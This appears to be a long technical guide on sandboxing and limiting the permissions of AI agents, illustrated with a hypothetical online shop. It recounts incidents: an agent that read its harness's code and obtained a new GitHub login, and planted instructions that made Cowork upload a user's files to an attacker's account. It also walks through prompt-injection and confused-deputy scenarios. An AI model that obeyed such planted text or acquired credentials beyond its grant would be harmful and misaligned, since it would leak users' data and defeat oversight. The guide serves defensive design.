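A virtual machine goes further by giving the program a complete simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine, and the processor enforces the separation. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Amazon's Firecracker simulates only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine, because every simulated device is code that an attacker could target. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that a default Firecracker machine starts in under 125 milliseconds. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon moved customers of Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand, onto these machines. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for Azure SRE Agent so that each agent would have its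 own kernel.

A full virtual machine suits an agent that needs a normal operating system with a desktop and many devices, but it isn't clearly safer than a microVM, because the extra devices give an attacker more targets. The order of the middle methods is also debatable. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, while the community guide *Agent Sandboxing* ranks Firecracker a step above gVisor. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine protects against attacks that read secrets through side effects in a shared processor, a risk that only separate hardware removes.

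Strength in this sense only measures how well a sandbox prevents a program from breaking out. In the failures that taught Anthropic most about its own products, data left through a route that someone had deliberately allowed. The company reports that the standard components (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor) have held up, while its own code around them has failed. Whether sandboxes would also hold against very capable models is disputed. A builder who has chosen a microVM still has to decide which files to put in it and where it may connect.

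Willison (2026) complains that the makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, so it's hard to know how far to trust them.

### Files, quotas and disposable workspaces

An agent in an empty sandbox can't do much, so the builder has to let some files in. The usual way is to mount a folder from the host, which makes it appear inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third suits a folder of documents that the agent should add to and correct, though the agent may still be able to destroy a document's contents by overwriting them.

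A mounted folder can contain a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut that points to a file somewhere else. Anthropic warns that the software checking file paths must follow such links before it decides whether a path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder could give the agent access to a file outside it.

Files that the agent writes inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it later. If the agent edits a project's code, somebody will eventually run that code on a machine with more access. Some files take effect automatically, such as scripts that run whenever a developer opens a terminal or saves a version of the code. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to a list of such files, even inside the project folder, and to the files that hold its own permissions. For ordinary code, the shop's engineers have to catch harmful changes when they review it before a release.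 Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises users to look through every writable folder after an unattended run.

An agent may write a test that never finishes or a script that fills the disk, and on a shared machine this could stop everyone's work. *Agent Sandboxing* recommends hard limits on processor time, memory and disk use. The operating system can enforce these through control groups, and a virtual machine has a fixed amount of memory from the start. The builder can also set a time limit after which the harness closes the sandbox, even if something is still running.

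Many builders also give each task a fresh sandbox, which the harness deletes when the task ends. Docker (2026) offers such sandboxes for coding agents, each in its own microVM, so an agent can install packages or delete files without changing the developer's machine. Deleting the sandbox also removes anything an attacker planted during the task.

Longer jobs need to keep some of their work, which brings back part of the risk. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes starting either from a manifest, which lists the files and folders that a fresh workspace should contain, or from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of an earlier workspace. A manifest gives every task the same known starting point. A snapshot lets the agent avoid repeating work, but if it includes a file with planted instructions, the next task starts with them too. Anthropic expects attacks on saved state to become more common as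 agents carry more of it from one session to the next.

### Keeping the harness outside

If the harness runs in the same place as the code that the model writes, that code can interfere with it. The first version of Azure SRE Agent kept the harness, the credentials and the model's code on one machine, a layout Microsoft had adopted from coding assistants. During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired. Because the agent could read the harness's source code, it could start a new login. A researcher completed the login when the agent asked, and the agent stored the new credentials. The harness was supposed to control the agent's authority, but the agent had taken over that job.

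Microsoft now runs the harness in a trusted environment and the model's code in a microVM, which shares no files with that environment and connects to it only through a narrow interface. The agent has full control inside the microVM and can install any software. Passwords for other services stay outside, where a credential proxy adds them to approved requests. Microsoft also considered stricter checks within the harness but concluded that they would not have been enough. A check can inspect a command before it runs, but code on the same machine can inspect, change or shut down the check.

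OpenAI recommends the same split for agents that developers build with its tools. The harness keeps the approvals, audit logs and record of progress, and the sandbox holds the files and runs the commands. OpenAI accepts running the harness inside the sandbox for prototypes because it's convenient. In April 2026, it added built-in support for sandboxes to its developer kit (OpenAI, *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026).

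Anthropic adopted this design partly for reliability. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept everything for a session in one container, including the harness, the event log and the code the model wrote. If the container crashed, the session was lost. Engineers also couldn't easily investigate a stuck container, because it often held the customer's data. The layout was unsafe too, since an attacker who planted an instruction only had to get the model to read the credentials stored in the same container.

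In the new design, the harness treats the sandbox like any other tool. It sends a command and gets text back. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new container. The log is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox, so if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event. Sessions also start faster, because the service creates a container only when the model needs one.

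The split protects the harness from the model's code but not from the model's requests. If the harness offers a tool that deletes databases, the model can call it however strong the sandbox is, because the harness runs the deletion outside the sandbox.

### The network boundary

Egress control uses rules enforced outside the agent to limit which network destinations it can reach and which requests it can send. The safest starting point is to block everything and then allow individual destinations. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, for example, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The command gives the proxy the name of the site it wants, and the proxy makes the connection only if that name is on an allowlist. A program that can't use the proxy can't connect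 at all.

After a name passes the list, the proxy looks up its address and refuses the connection if the address belongs to the user's own machine or to the service that cloud machines use to fetch information about themselves. Without this check, a permitted name could lead to services that trust any request from the same computer.

By default, the proxy can't read encrypted traffic, and it relies on the site name the program gives. Anthropic acknowledges that a deceptive program may be able to reach a site that isn't on the list. It advises users who need a stronger guarantee to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

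Anthropic treats file limits and network limits as effective only when used together. An agent that can read everything and connect anywhere can send out a company's passwords. If only its file access is restricted, it can still send out the files it needs for its work. An agent with only network restrictions may be able to remove them by changing a system file.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to reach and how well its user can supervise it.

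The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The code can't access the user's computer. The remaining dangers are those of any shared server, so Anthropic has to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other. This design keeps the files on the user's computer very safe, but the agent can't work on them there.

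Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, so it runs on the developer's machine, with the process sandbox as an option. A part of the program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Some legitimate tools don't work in the sandbox, so Claude can ask to rerun a blocked command without it. This also allows a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click to let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic accepts this risk because most users are developers who can read the command.

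Claude Cowork's users mostly can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic isolates the agent with a full virtual machine on the user's computer, a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. The only parts of the host visible inside it are the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay outside. The virtual machine gets its own session token, which has fewer permissions and which Anthropic can cancel separately.

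In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. No component outside could let a command bypass the boundary, so an attacker couldn't trick one into doing so. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now keep talking to the user and help with the repair when the virtual machine crashes.

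Anthropic judges that moving the agent's loop out of the virtual machine reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the model's code can reach. This seems right for that code, and the resulting design resembles what Microsoft and OpenAI recommend. But the loop now handles untrusted text on the user's own computer, so a flaw in it could do damage that the virtual machine would previously have contained.

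Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the machine tended to break them, and some had to connect to programs on the host, such as a database. These servers now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which to permit. If an agent uses many of them, the virtual machine isolates only part of what the agent can do.

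### How an approved address leaked files

Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, api.anthropic.com, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that this entry was enough to leak a user's files. The attacker first had to get a file into the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

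Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as the grant of a capability, because the agent can then do anything that anyone can do at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. The entry for api.anthropic.com let Cowork send questions to the model, which it needed to do, but also allowed file uploads to any account for which the agent had a key. An entry for any large service likewise doesn't distinguish between functions or accounts. Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can let data leak, because strangers have accounts there too.

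The fix adds the missing distinction between accounts. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes on only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so it blocks any request with the attacker's key. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Uploads still work, but only to the account of the user who started the session.

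Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request made with the attacker's key from a normal request by one of the attacker's own programs. Only at the virtual machine can the request be traced to someone else's session. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. Under Microsoft's rule of keeping controls out of the agent's reach, the proxy would be better placed on the host, just outside the virtual machine, where the origin of the traffic is still known.

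Before adding each entry, a builder can apply the same reasoning and ask what a stranger with an account at that address could receive from the agent. For example, programmers download code libraries from public package registries, but these usually also accept uploads from anyone with an account. If the agent just needs to download libraries, the builder can set up a private copy of the registry that only allows downloads.

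### Keeping critical systems out of reach

The surest way to protect a live system is to have the agent work on a copy instead. Much of what an agent does with live systems is reading or trying things out, and a copy is enough for both.

A read replica is a copy of a database that users can read but not change. It receives every change from the original, usually within seconds. An online shop's agent connected to the replica can search last night's orders but can't alter them. A read-only login to the original database should have the same effect, but only if somebody has set its permissions correctly. A typical replica refuses changes from every login, including an administrator's. The replica also handles badly written queries that could otherwise slow down the shop for its customers. Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than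 one that can change live data.

A replica does not keep data confidential, so the agent in the Supabase demonstration could have read the private tables just as easily on one. For many tasks, the builder can leave out the sensitive columns or replace names and card details with made-up values. A replica also does not work as a backup, because a deletion in the original reaches it within seconds.

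A staging copy is a second installation of the whole system, with its own servers and database, where engineers test changes before releasing them. The agent can restart servers, change the database structure and make mistakes there. The copy should contain invented data, because a staging system full of real customer records needs as much protection as the live one. Anthropic gives similar advice for unfamiliar remote tools, saying users should run them against fake data first. But some faults appear only under real traffic or with one customer's unusual order, so a fix that works in staging may still fail in the live shop.

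Copies help only if nothing in them gives access to the originals. A stray access token like the one at PocketOS would undo the separation. Cloud providers let a company keep its systems in separate accounts, each with its own administrators and credentials. A token from the staging account doesn't work in the live account unless somebody has deliberately connected the two. If the company also keeps live credentials out of the staging account, an agent that searches every file there will find nothing that works outside it. Backups belong in a third account, where the live system can add new copies but nobody outside the account can delete old ones.

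### The layout for the shop's agent

For the online shop's maintenance agent, these pieces fit together as follows:

| Place | What is there | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A new microVM for each alert or ticket, with a copy of the shop's code, recent logs (read-only) and a small test database of invented customers | Anything, within the quotas, until the harness deletes it |
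| Harness | A separate machine with the agent loop, the approval requests and the record of all actions | Send it tool calls |
| Network proxy | An allowlist with two entries: the shop's private copy of the package registry, and the staging shop | Download packages; use the staging shop |
| Read replica | Recent orders, without names, addresses or payment details | Have the harness run queries and return the rows |
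| Staging shop | A full copy in its own cloud account, with invented data and a payment service in test mode | Deploy code, restart servers, change the database |
| Live shop | The live account, with the real database and web servers | Request a few fixed operations from the harness, such as restarting one web server |
| Backups | A third account | Nothing |

When the alert about failing checkouts arrives, the harness starts a microVM and copies the shop's code into it. The agent has no connection to the live database, so it asks the harness for the failed orders, and the harness fetches them from the replica. They all come from one region, and the agent finds the fault in that region's sales tax calculation. It reproduces the fault with invented orders in its test database, writes a fix and tries it in the staging shop. The harness then copies the changed lines out of the sandbox, puts them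 on a separate branch, sends the engineer the approval request and deletes the microVM.

If the agent misreads the problem and wipes a database, it wipes the test one, and the harness can start another microVM in less than a second. If a customer's ticket contains planted instructions to collect customer addresses and send them to a website, the agent finds no addresses in the replica, and the proxy blocks the website. The agent can't leak anything through the ticket system either, because the harness lets it choose labels from a fixed list but not write text.

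The code leaves the sandbox through the harness because adding the code-hosting service to the allowlist would be risky. An agent that could connect to it directly might push the shop's source code to a stranger's repository. The harness writes only to new branches in the shop's own repository.

The sandbox does not protect the live shop. When the agent asks for a restart, the harness performs it in the live account with a credential for that account. If that credential can also stop the database or delete a server, the shop's safety depends on the few lines of code that turn the agent's request into a command.

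## Giving the agent only the permissions its task needs

A sandboxed agent still has to use some real services, as the online shop's agent does when it asks the harness to restart a live web server. The agent's permissions inside each service also have to be narrow, because neither the sandbox nor a list of approved destinations makes that use safe. Microsoft points out that an agent has to reach services such as GitHub and Azure to do its work, and those are often where someone would use a stolen credential.

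Most agents start with far more authority than they need. According to *PRISM* (2026), the usual practice is to authorize the agent once per session and list every tool from every connected server in its prompt. The model then often picks a more powerful tool than the task requires. In a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), six agents did this in more than 30% of cases.

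### The levels of least privilege

A builder can narrow an agent's authority at five levels:

| Level | What the limit controls | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | An agent answering a question about delivery times has no refund tool |
| Calls | Which tools it may use at this point in the task | The agent can refund only after the harness has matched the ticket to an order |
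| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Refunds of up to $50, and only on that order |
| Data | What a call returns | The items and status of the order, without the customer's address |
| Delegation | What the agent can pass on to other agents | A sub-agent that searches the logs gets no refund tool |

Limiting an agent's tools can by itself reduce the blast radius substantially. *PRISM* describes a system that sorts tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools, and chooses the role from the task description before the agent starts. Each role had 78.3% fewer privileges than full access, and the blast radius fell to 15.9% of its original size. The agent completed 78.2% of its tasks.

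An agent with only a few tools can still do a lot with them. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money, which takes a recipient and an amount. If the only rule is that the agent may use this tool, it can send any amount to anyone. Limiting the data that tools return also helps, because an agent can't leak what it never received. In the Supabase demonstration, if the tool had returned only the list of tickets, the agent would have had nothing to collect for the attacker.

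Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should check permissions at each tool call instead of once at the start. It isn't clear until the call what the agent is trying to do, with which input values, and on whose behalf.

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to a particular tool and may set conditions on the arguments. When the model requests a call, the checker looks up the rules for that tool and tries the forbidding rules first. If no rule matches, it refuses the call. No model takes part in this decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. After a refusal, the agent normally receives an error message with the reason and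 can continue its task.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, but the request often doesn't contain enough information. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also require another tool. The agent finds both the legitimate instruction and the malicious one in text returned by a tool.

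Progent treats policy changes that widen an agent's permissions differently from those that only narrow them. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that decides logical statements, compares it with the current one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient therefore takes effect immediately, while adding the tool for sending email has to wait for approval. A planted instruction may fool the model that proposes policies, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without approval.

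Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attack instructions in the tool results of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office agents. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

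In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system automatically approve every policy change that expanded the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from the quality of the policies the model wrote, not from the approval step. Keeping the first policy unchanged also cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so this might not tire a reviewer much.

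*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examines an earlier version of Progent, notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that it checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent tells its user. Some harmful calls also comply with the policy. In the Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but lets the agent write anything in the message. An attacker could also trick a travel-booking agent into choosing one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo test as beyond Progent's scope.

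Attack rates are also an incomplete measure of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should cover both what an agent did and which unauthorized effects remained possible. An agent that could have refunded every order in a shop but didn't would have the same attack rate as one that couldn't.

### A refund rule for the shop

Suppose the shop wants its agent to give small refunds without waiting for a person. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and the payment provider returns the money to the original card. A customer writes that a mug in order 48213 arrived broken. The harness finds the order linked to the ticket in the shop's records and fills in this rule:

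```
allow issue_refund(order, amount)
  when order == 48213 and amount > 0 and amount <= 50
otherwise refuse and reply:
  "Only refunds of up to $50 on order 48213 are possible."
```

The agent asks to refund $32 on order 48213. The tool, the order and the amount all match the rule, so the harness passes the request to the payment provider.

The ticket also contains a planted line claiming that the shop owes the customer $45 on order 51077, and the agent asks to refund that too. The amount is low enough, but the order number doesn't match, so the checker refuses the call and returns the message. It doesn't have to determine whether someone tricked the agent or the agent mixed up two orders.

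The rule is only safe if the order number comes from the shop's records. If the harness took it from the text of the ticket, the customer could choose it. The rule also applies to each call separately, so the agent could refund $50 on the same order again and again. The harness has to keep a running total for each order and for the day, and refuse any refund that would push either total over its limit. Surapani and colleagues name aggregation bounds, limits on what separately permitted actions can add up to, as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

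### Limits on MCP servers and their tools

A checker on tool calls relies on each tool behaving as described. But many tools come from MCP servers that strangers wrote, and these servers often run with all the permissions of the user who installed them.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the server itself. Each server comes with a manifest listing the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making network connections. These capabilities are modeled on Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user turns each capability into a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or a connection to one website. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. One test server offers Google Maps searches but secretly switches to an attacker's address while it runs. AgentBound lets it contact only Google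 Maps, so the connection to the attacker fails.

Bühler and colleagues had a model write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code, and asked the developers of 96 of them to check the result. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but about three quarters of the developers never replied, and the figure is based on only 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them acceptances. A second check provides stronger evidence. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and these agreed with the model's on 787 of 816 entries. In most of the disagreements, the model had left out a capability, which might stop a server from working but wouldn't expose the user.

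AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that needed a file, command or network address outside the permitted ones. It couldn't stop attacks that stayed within them. For example, the description of a server that tells the time contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, and the agent followed it using a different server. Both servers did only what their manifests allowed. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and up to about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time. These figures don't measure how many tasks an agent can still complete.

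A server can also change after the user has approved it. Microsoft recently closed a gap that let an MCP server expand what it offered after approval, which the protocol had no way to detect. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that a tool's definition at every call must be identical to the one the user approved. A harness can enforce this by saving the approved definition and comparing it with the current one at each call.

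AgentBound sets its limits when a server starts, but the right limit can differ from one call to the next. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets limits for each call. The system first analyses a tool's source code and lists everything the tool could do to its surroundings, such as writing files or contacting the network. This reveals undisclosed behaviour, such as a file-writing tool also sending usage statistics to an outside server.

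The analysis can't determine in advance which file a call will write to, so on its own it would have to treat every file on the computer as a possible target. The tool's developer therefore puts each such operation in its own small sandbox, with new limits for each call, and the analysis checks that the developer hasn't missed any. The agent's software can then let one call write to the project folder and the next call write nowhere.

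Adam and colleagues tried a prototype in three coding scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. The prototype gave the right result in all six cases, and code analysis alone in five. A single sandbox around the whole server, with fixed rules, got three right, no better than having no protection. It allowed two of the harmful versions and blocked a harmless one.

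Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to show how often it does. Adam and colleagues also supplied the correct policy for each call, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could produce such policies in practice. Their prototype can analyse only tools written in Rust, whereas Bühler and colleagues cite a figure that 93.3% of MCP servers use JavaScript or Python.

### Hiding dangerous tools until the task needs them

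The harness can remove risky tools from the model's list instead of judging risky calls. An agent asked to summarize an email doesn't need a tool for sending one, and if the tool isn't there, text planted in the email can't make the agent use it.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a harness that chooses which tools the model sees at every step. Each tool is first given a risk level, and each risky tool is also given a set of facts that must hold before it is used. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. At each step, the harness works out which tools lead towards the goal, and it shows a risky tool only if all the facts it requires have been established. When a fact is missing, the harness offers a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If there is no trustworthy way to establish the fact, the harness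 fails closed and asks for help.

Their benchmark, RiskGate, has 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looks useful before its use is authorized. Iyer and Babu first replaced the model with a simple program that obeys every planted instruction if it can see the necessary tool. The filters differed only in which tools they showed:

| Tools shown at each step | Planted instructions that led to a dangerous call |
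|---|---|
| All tools | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 75% |
| Those that lead towards the goal, whatever their risk | 25% |
| Those that lead towards the goal, with risky ones hidden until authorized | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five filters. In a repeat of the last two comparisons on the 80 harder tasks, seven language models each had the same rates of 25% and 0%.

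The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that isn't available. The more informative result is that the agents could still finish their work, though this depended on careful settings. The method also weighs risk against the length of each route to the goal, and when Iyer and Babu gave risk too little weight, the agent failed half of the tasks that required a dangerous tool.

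The protection also depends on where the facts come from. If a planted instruction can mark a recipient as confirmed, the tool appears and the protection fails. This method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible, so an address planted in an email could still end up as the recipient. The shop's agent therefore needs both kinds of limit. The harness hides the refund tool until it has matched the ticket to an order, and the refund rule then checks the order number and the amount.

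### Rules on the path to a call

An agent's permissions can also depend on which tools and agents passed information along before a call. In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules for the whole system that individual programs can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. SEAgent labels each tool, agent and database by properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether anyone has vetted its content. During a task, it tracks which agents and tools have passed information to each other in a graph, and its rules forbid certain paths through that graph. One rule blocks sensitive changes whenever the path leading to them includes unvetted content from outside.

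Such rules can stop an attack in which no agent exceeds its own permissions. Suppose a household installs a search agent from an unknown developer, and before every search it asks the household's other agents to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it complies, becoming a confused deputy. SEAgent blocks the request because the path to the lock starts with an unverified agent.

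SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Against an unprotected agent, 39.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and between 7% and 80% succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack.

Ji and colleagues measured utility separately on API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. When they merged each conversation into a single request, the agent made correct calls about as often with SEAgent as without it, and SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. With the original conversations, correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall, and from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools. Some of this loss may come from the separate memory that SEAgent uses between requests, not from its rules. Another test, with several agents, ran without any rules, so it doesn't show how much work the rules would block.

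The perfect defence depended on human-checked labels and very broad rules. In both of the wrongly blocked API-Bank tasks, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The rule that blocked them would probably also stop the shop's agent from refunding anyone, because every refund starts with a customer's message. The shop would have to write an exception, which would need its own limit, such as the refund rule.

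SEAgent also allows calls that no rule covers, whereas Progent refuses them. Allowing them interrupts less work but gives up the protection of fail-safe defaults.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

A service also needs a way to identify whom the agent is acting for. In the Help Net Security interview, Vinay Thakker rejects letting the agent log in as the person who started it, though that is the simplest solution. The agent would have access to everything that person can reach, and nobody could tell from the logs whether the person or the agent had taken an action.

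Thakker would always give the agent its own account. This is enough when the agent works for the whole business, such as when it sorts support tickets. The account might be able to read the queue and change labels, but do nothing else. When the agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity. The service then allows only actions that both the agent and the person are permitted to take, and records both names.

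The present task sets a third limit, so the full rule is:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ caller's permissions ∩ task's permissions

At the shop, the agent's account allows it to read orders and issue refunds. If a junior employee asks it for a refund, the service rejects the request because the employee isn't allowed to give refunds. If a manager asks for a sales report, the agent can read orders but can't issue refunds, because the report doesn't require them. An instruction to issue a refund, hidden in an order's delivery notes, would therefore fail, even though both the agent and the manager are allowed to give refunds. When an alert starts the agent at night, there is no caller, so the agent's account and the task have to set the limits.

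Microsoft applies the caller's limits before the agent starts to reason. The caller's role determines which tools, memories and credentials the agent gets for that session. The agent's memory needs protection because several people share it. A user with few permissions could otherwise teach the agent a habit that it later follows while working for an administrator. Microsoft allows the environment to narrow the caller's authority but never allows the agent to widen it.

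The same principle applies when an agent starts a sub-agent to do part of the work. The sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, and normally a small one. If the shop's agent starts a sub-agent to search the logs, that sub-agent needs only permission to read logs. Surapani and colleagues describe authority in a well-designed system as shrinking at each step from person to agent to sub-agent.

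The subset rule doesn't cover an agent that asks an independent agent for help. The search agent in the smart-lock example had few permissions, but it got the door open by sending a message. To prevent this, the message has to include the sender's permission limits. The lock agent would then use only permissions that both agents have, so it wouldn't open the door, because the search agent has no permissions for the lock.

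### Credentials that the agent never holds

Limiting an agent's permissions does little good if the agent can obtain a credential that allows more. This happened to Microsoft in the early test in which an agent replaced its expired GitHub login with a researcher's help. The agent saved the new access token along with a refresh token, which can be used to obtain more access tokens. The boundary between the agent and the harness had failed.

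In another incident, an agent investigating a fault found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its memory, with a note never to use it. The secret was now in two more places, where nobody would think to look when replacing old credentials. Nothing prevented the model from reading and storing whatever the agent's tools returned.

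Microsoft addresses the first problem with its credential proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. When a program in the sandbox, such as the version-control tool git, needs to log in, it asks for a credential in the usual way. It receives a handle, a string that grants no access by itself, and sends the handle with its request. The proxy checks the handle at the edge of the sandbox and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential.

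Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. An agent with a handle for pushing changes to one branch of a repository can't use it to push to that branch again, access another repository or change the repository's settings. A thief who copied the handle would gain nothing. The proxy also renews expired logins, so the agent never has to deal with them.

The proxy wouldn't have prevented the second incident, in which the secret was part of a file the agent had permission to read. For such cases, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the results reach the model, but it can only remove secrets it recognizes.

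A credential proxy can become a confused deputy. Thakker warns against proxies that add a credential to any request the agent makes, because an attacker who controls the agent can then do everything the credential allows without stealing it. If all agents share one credential, nobody can tell from the logs which agent made a request. And if the proxy's secrets are stored on the agent's machine, they are hardly safer than they would be without the proxy. Thakker recommends giving each agent its own identity at the proxy, with narrow permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

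Microsoft's handles avoid the main mistake because each one is tied to an operation the system has approved. But an approved operation can still be a bad idea. For example, an agent allowed to push code to a branch can push faulty code, and the proxy will supply the credential for it.

For the shop, this design also reduces the danger from bugs in the harness. When the agent asks for a restart, the proxy obtains a credential that expires within minutes and can only restart the live web servers. If a bug in the harness turns the request into a command to stop the database, the cloud provider refuses it.

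### Agents that work through a screen

Rules on tool calls need tools with clear meanings. A refund tool, for example, takes an order number and an amount, which a rule can check. Many agents instead work through a browser or desktop, using mouse clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same spot on the screen might open a menu or pay an invoice, depending on what is displayed there. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies at this level. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover such agents. They suggest allowing clicks only in certain parts of the screen, but such a rule could fail whenever a window moves or a website changes its layout.

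This is a serious objection to relying on narrow permissions in general, because screen use is most valuable for services without an API.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies rules to the requests the browser sends to websites. However the agent moves the mouse, posting a comment on issue 745 produces a request that identifies the issue and contains the comment. A rule can allow this request and refuse one that deletes the project. Checking only the website's name would be too coarse because, as Adam and colleagues note, an agent may read posts and publish them on the same site. The website's developers have to explain what their requests mean, and predicting the right rules from a task described in plain language is still an unsolved problem.

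Coding agents have a similar problem with the command line. It is a single tool that can run almost any program, and a command to delete a file can be written in many ways. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another route. Thakker therefore prefers an allowlist of commands, such as those that build and test the project, to a list of forbidden ones.

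Account permissions still limit an agent when rules on its actions don't work. A website checks what the logged-in user is allowed to do, whichever buttons the agent clicks. If the agent has its own account that can only write comments, it can't delete the project. But few services let a customer create an account that can comment only on a single issue and expires after one task. An agent that works through a screen will therefore usually have more authority than its task requires, and its users have to depend more on isolation, approval and the model's behavior.

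## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't identify who prompted an action. The online shop lets its agent hide a product listing without approval, because customers sometimes report dangerous products and staff can easily restore a listing. Suppose a rival kettle seller opens a support ticket containing an instruction to hide the shop's best-selling kettle. If the agent follows it, it makes the same tool call from the same account as it would after a real safety report, so every permission check passes.

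Some builders therefore structure the program around the model so that untrusted text can't determine the agent's actions. Untrusted text is anything an outsider could have written, such as tickets, emails and web pages. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Unlike a filter, a program built this way doesn't have to recognize a planted instruction, so it makes no difference how the instruction is worded or how persuasive it is.

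### Two rules of thumb

A builder can start by checking which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this flaw, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. The makers usually fixed it by blocking the route the data took out.

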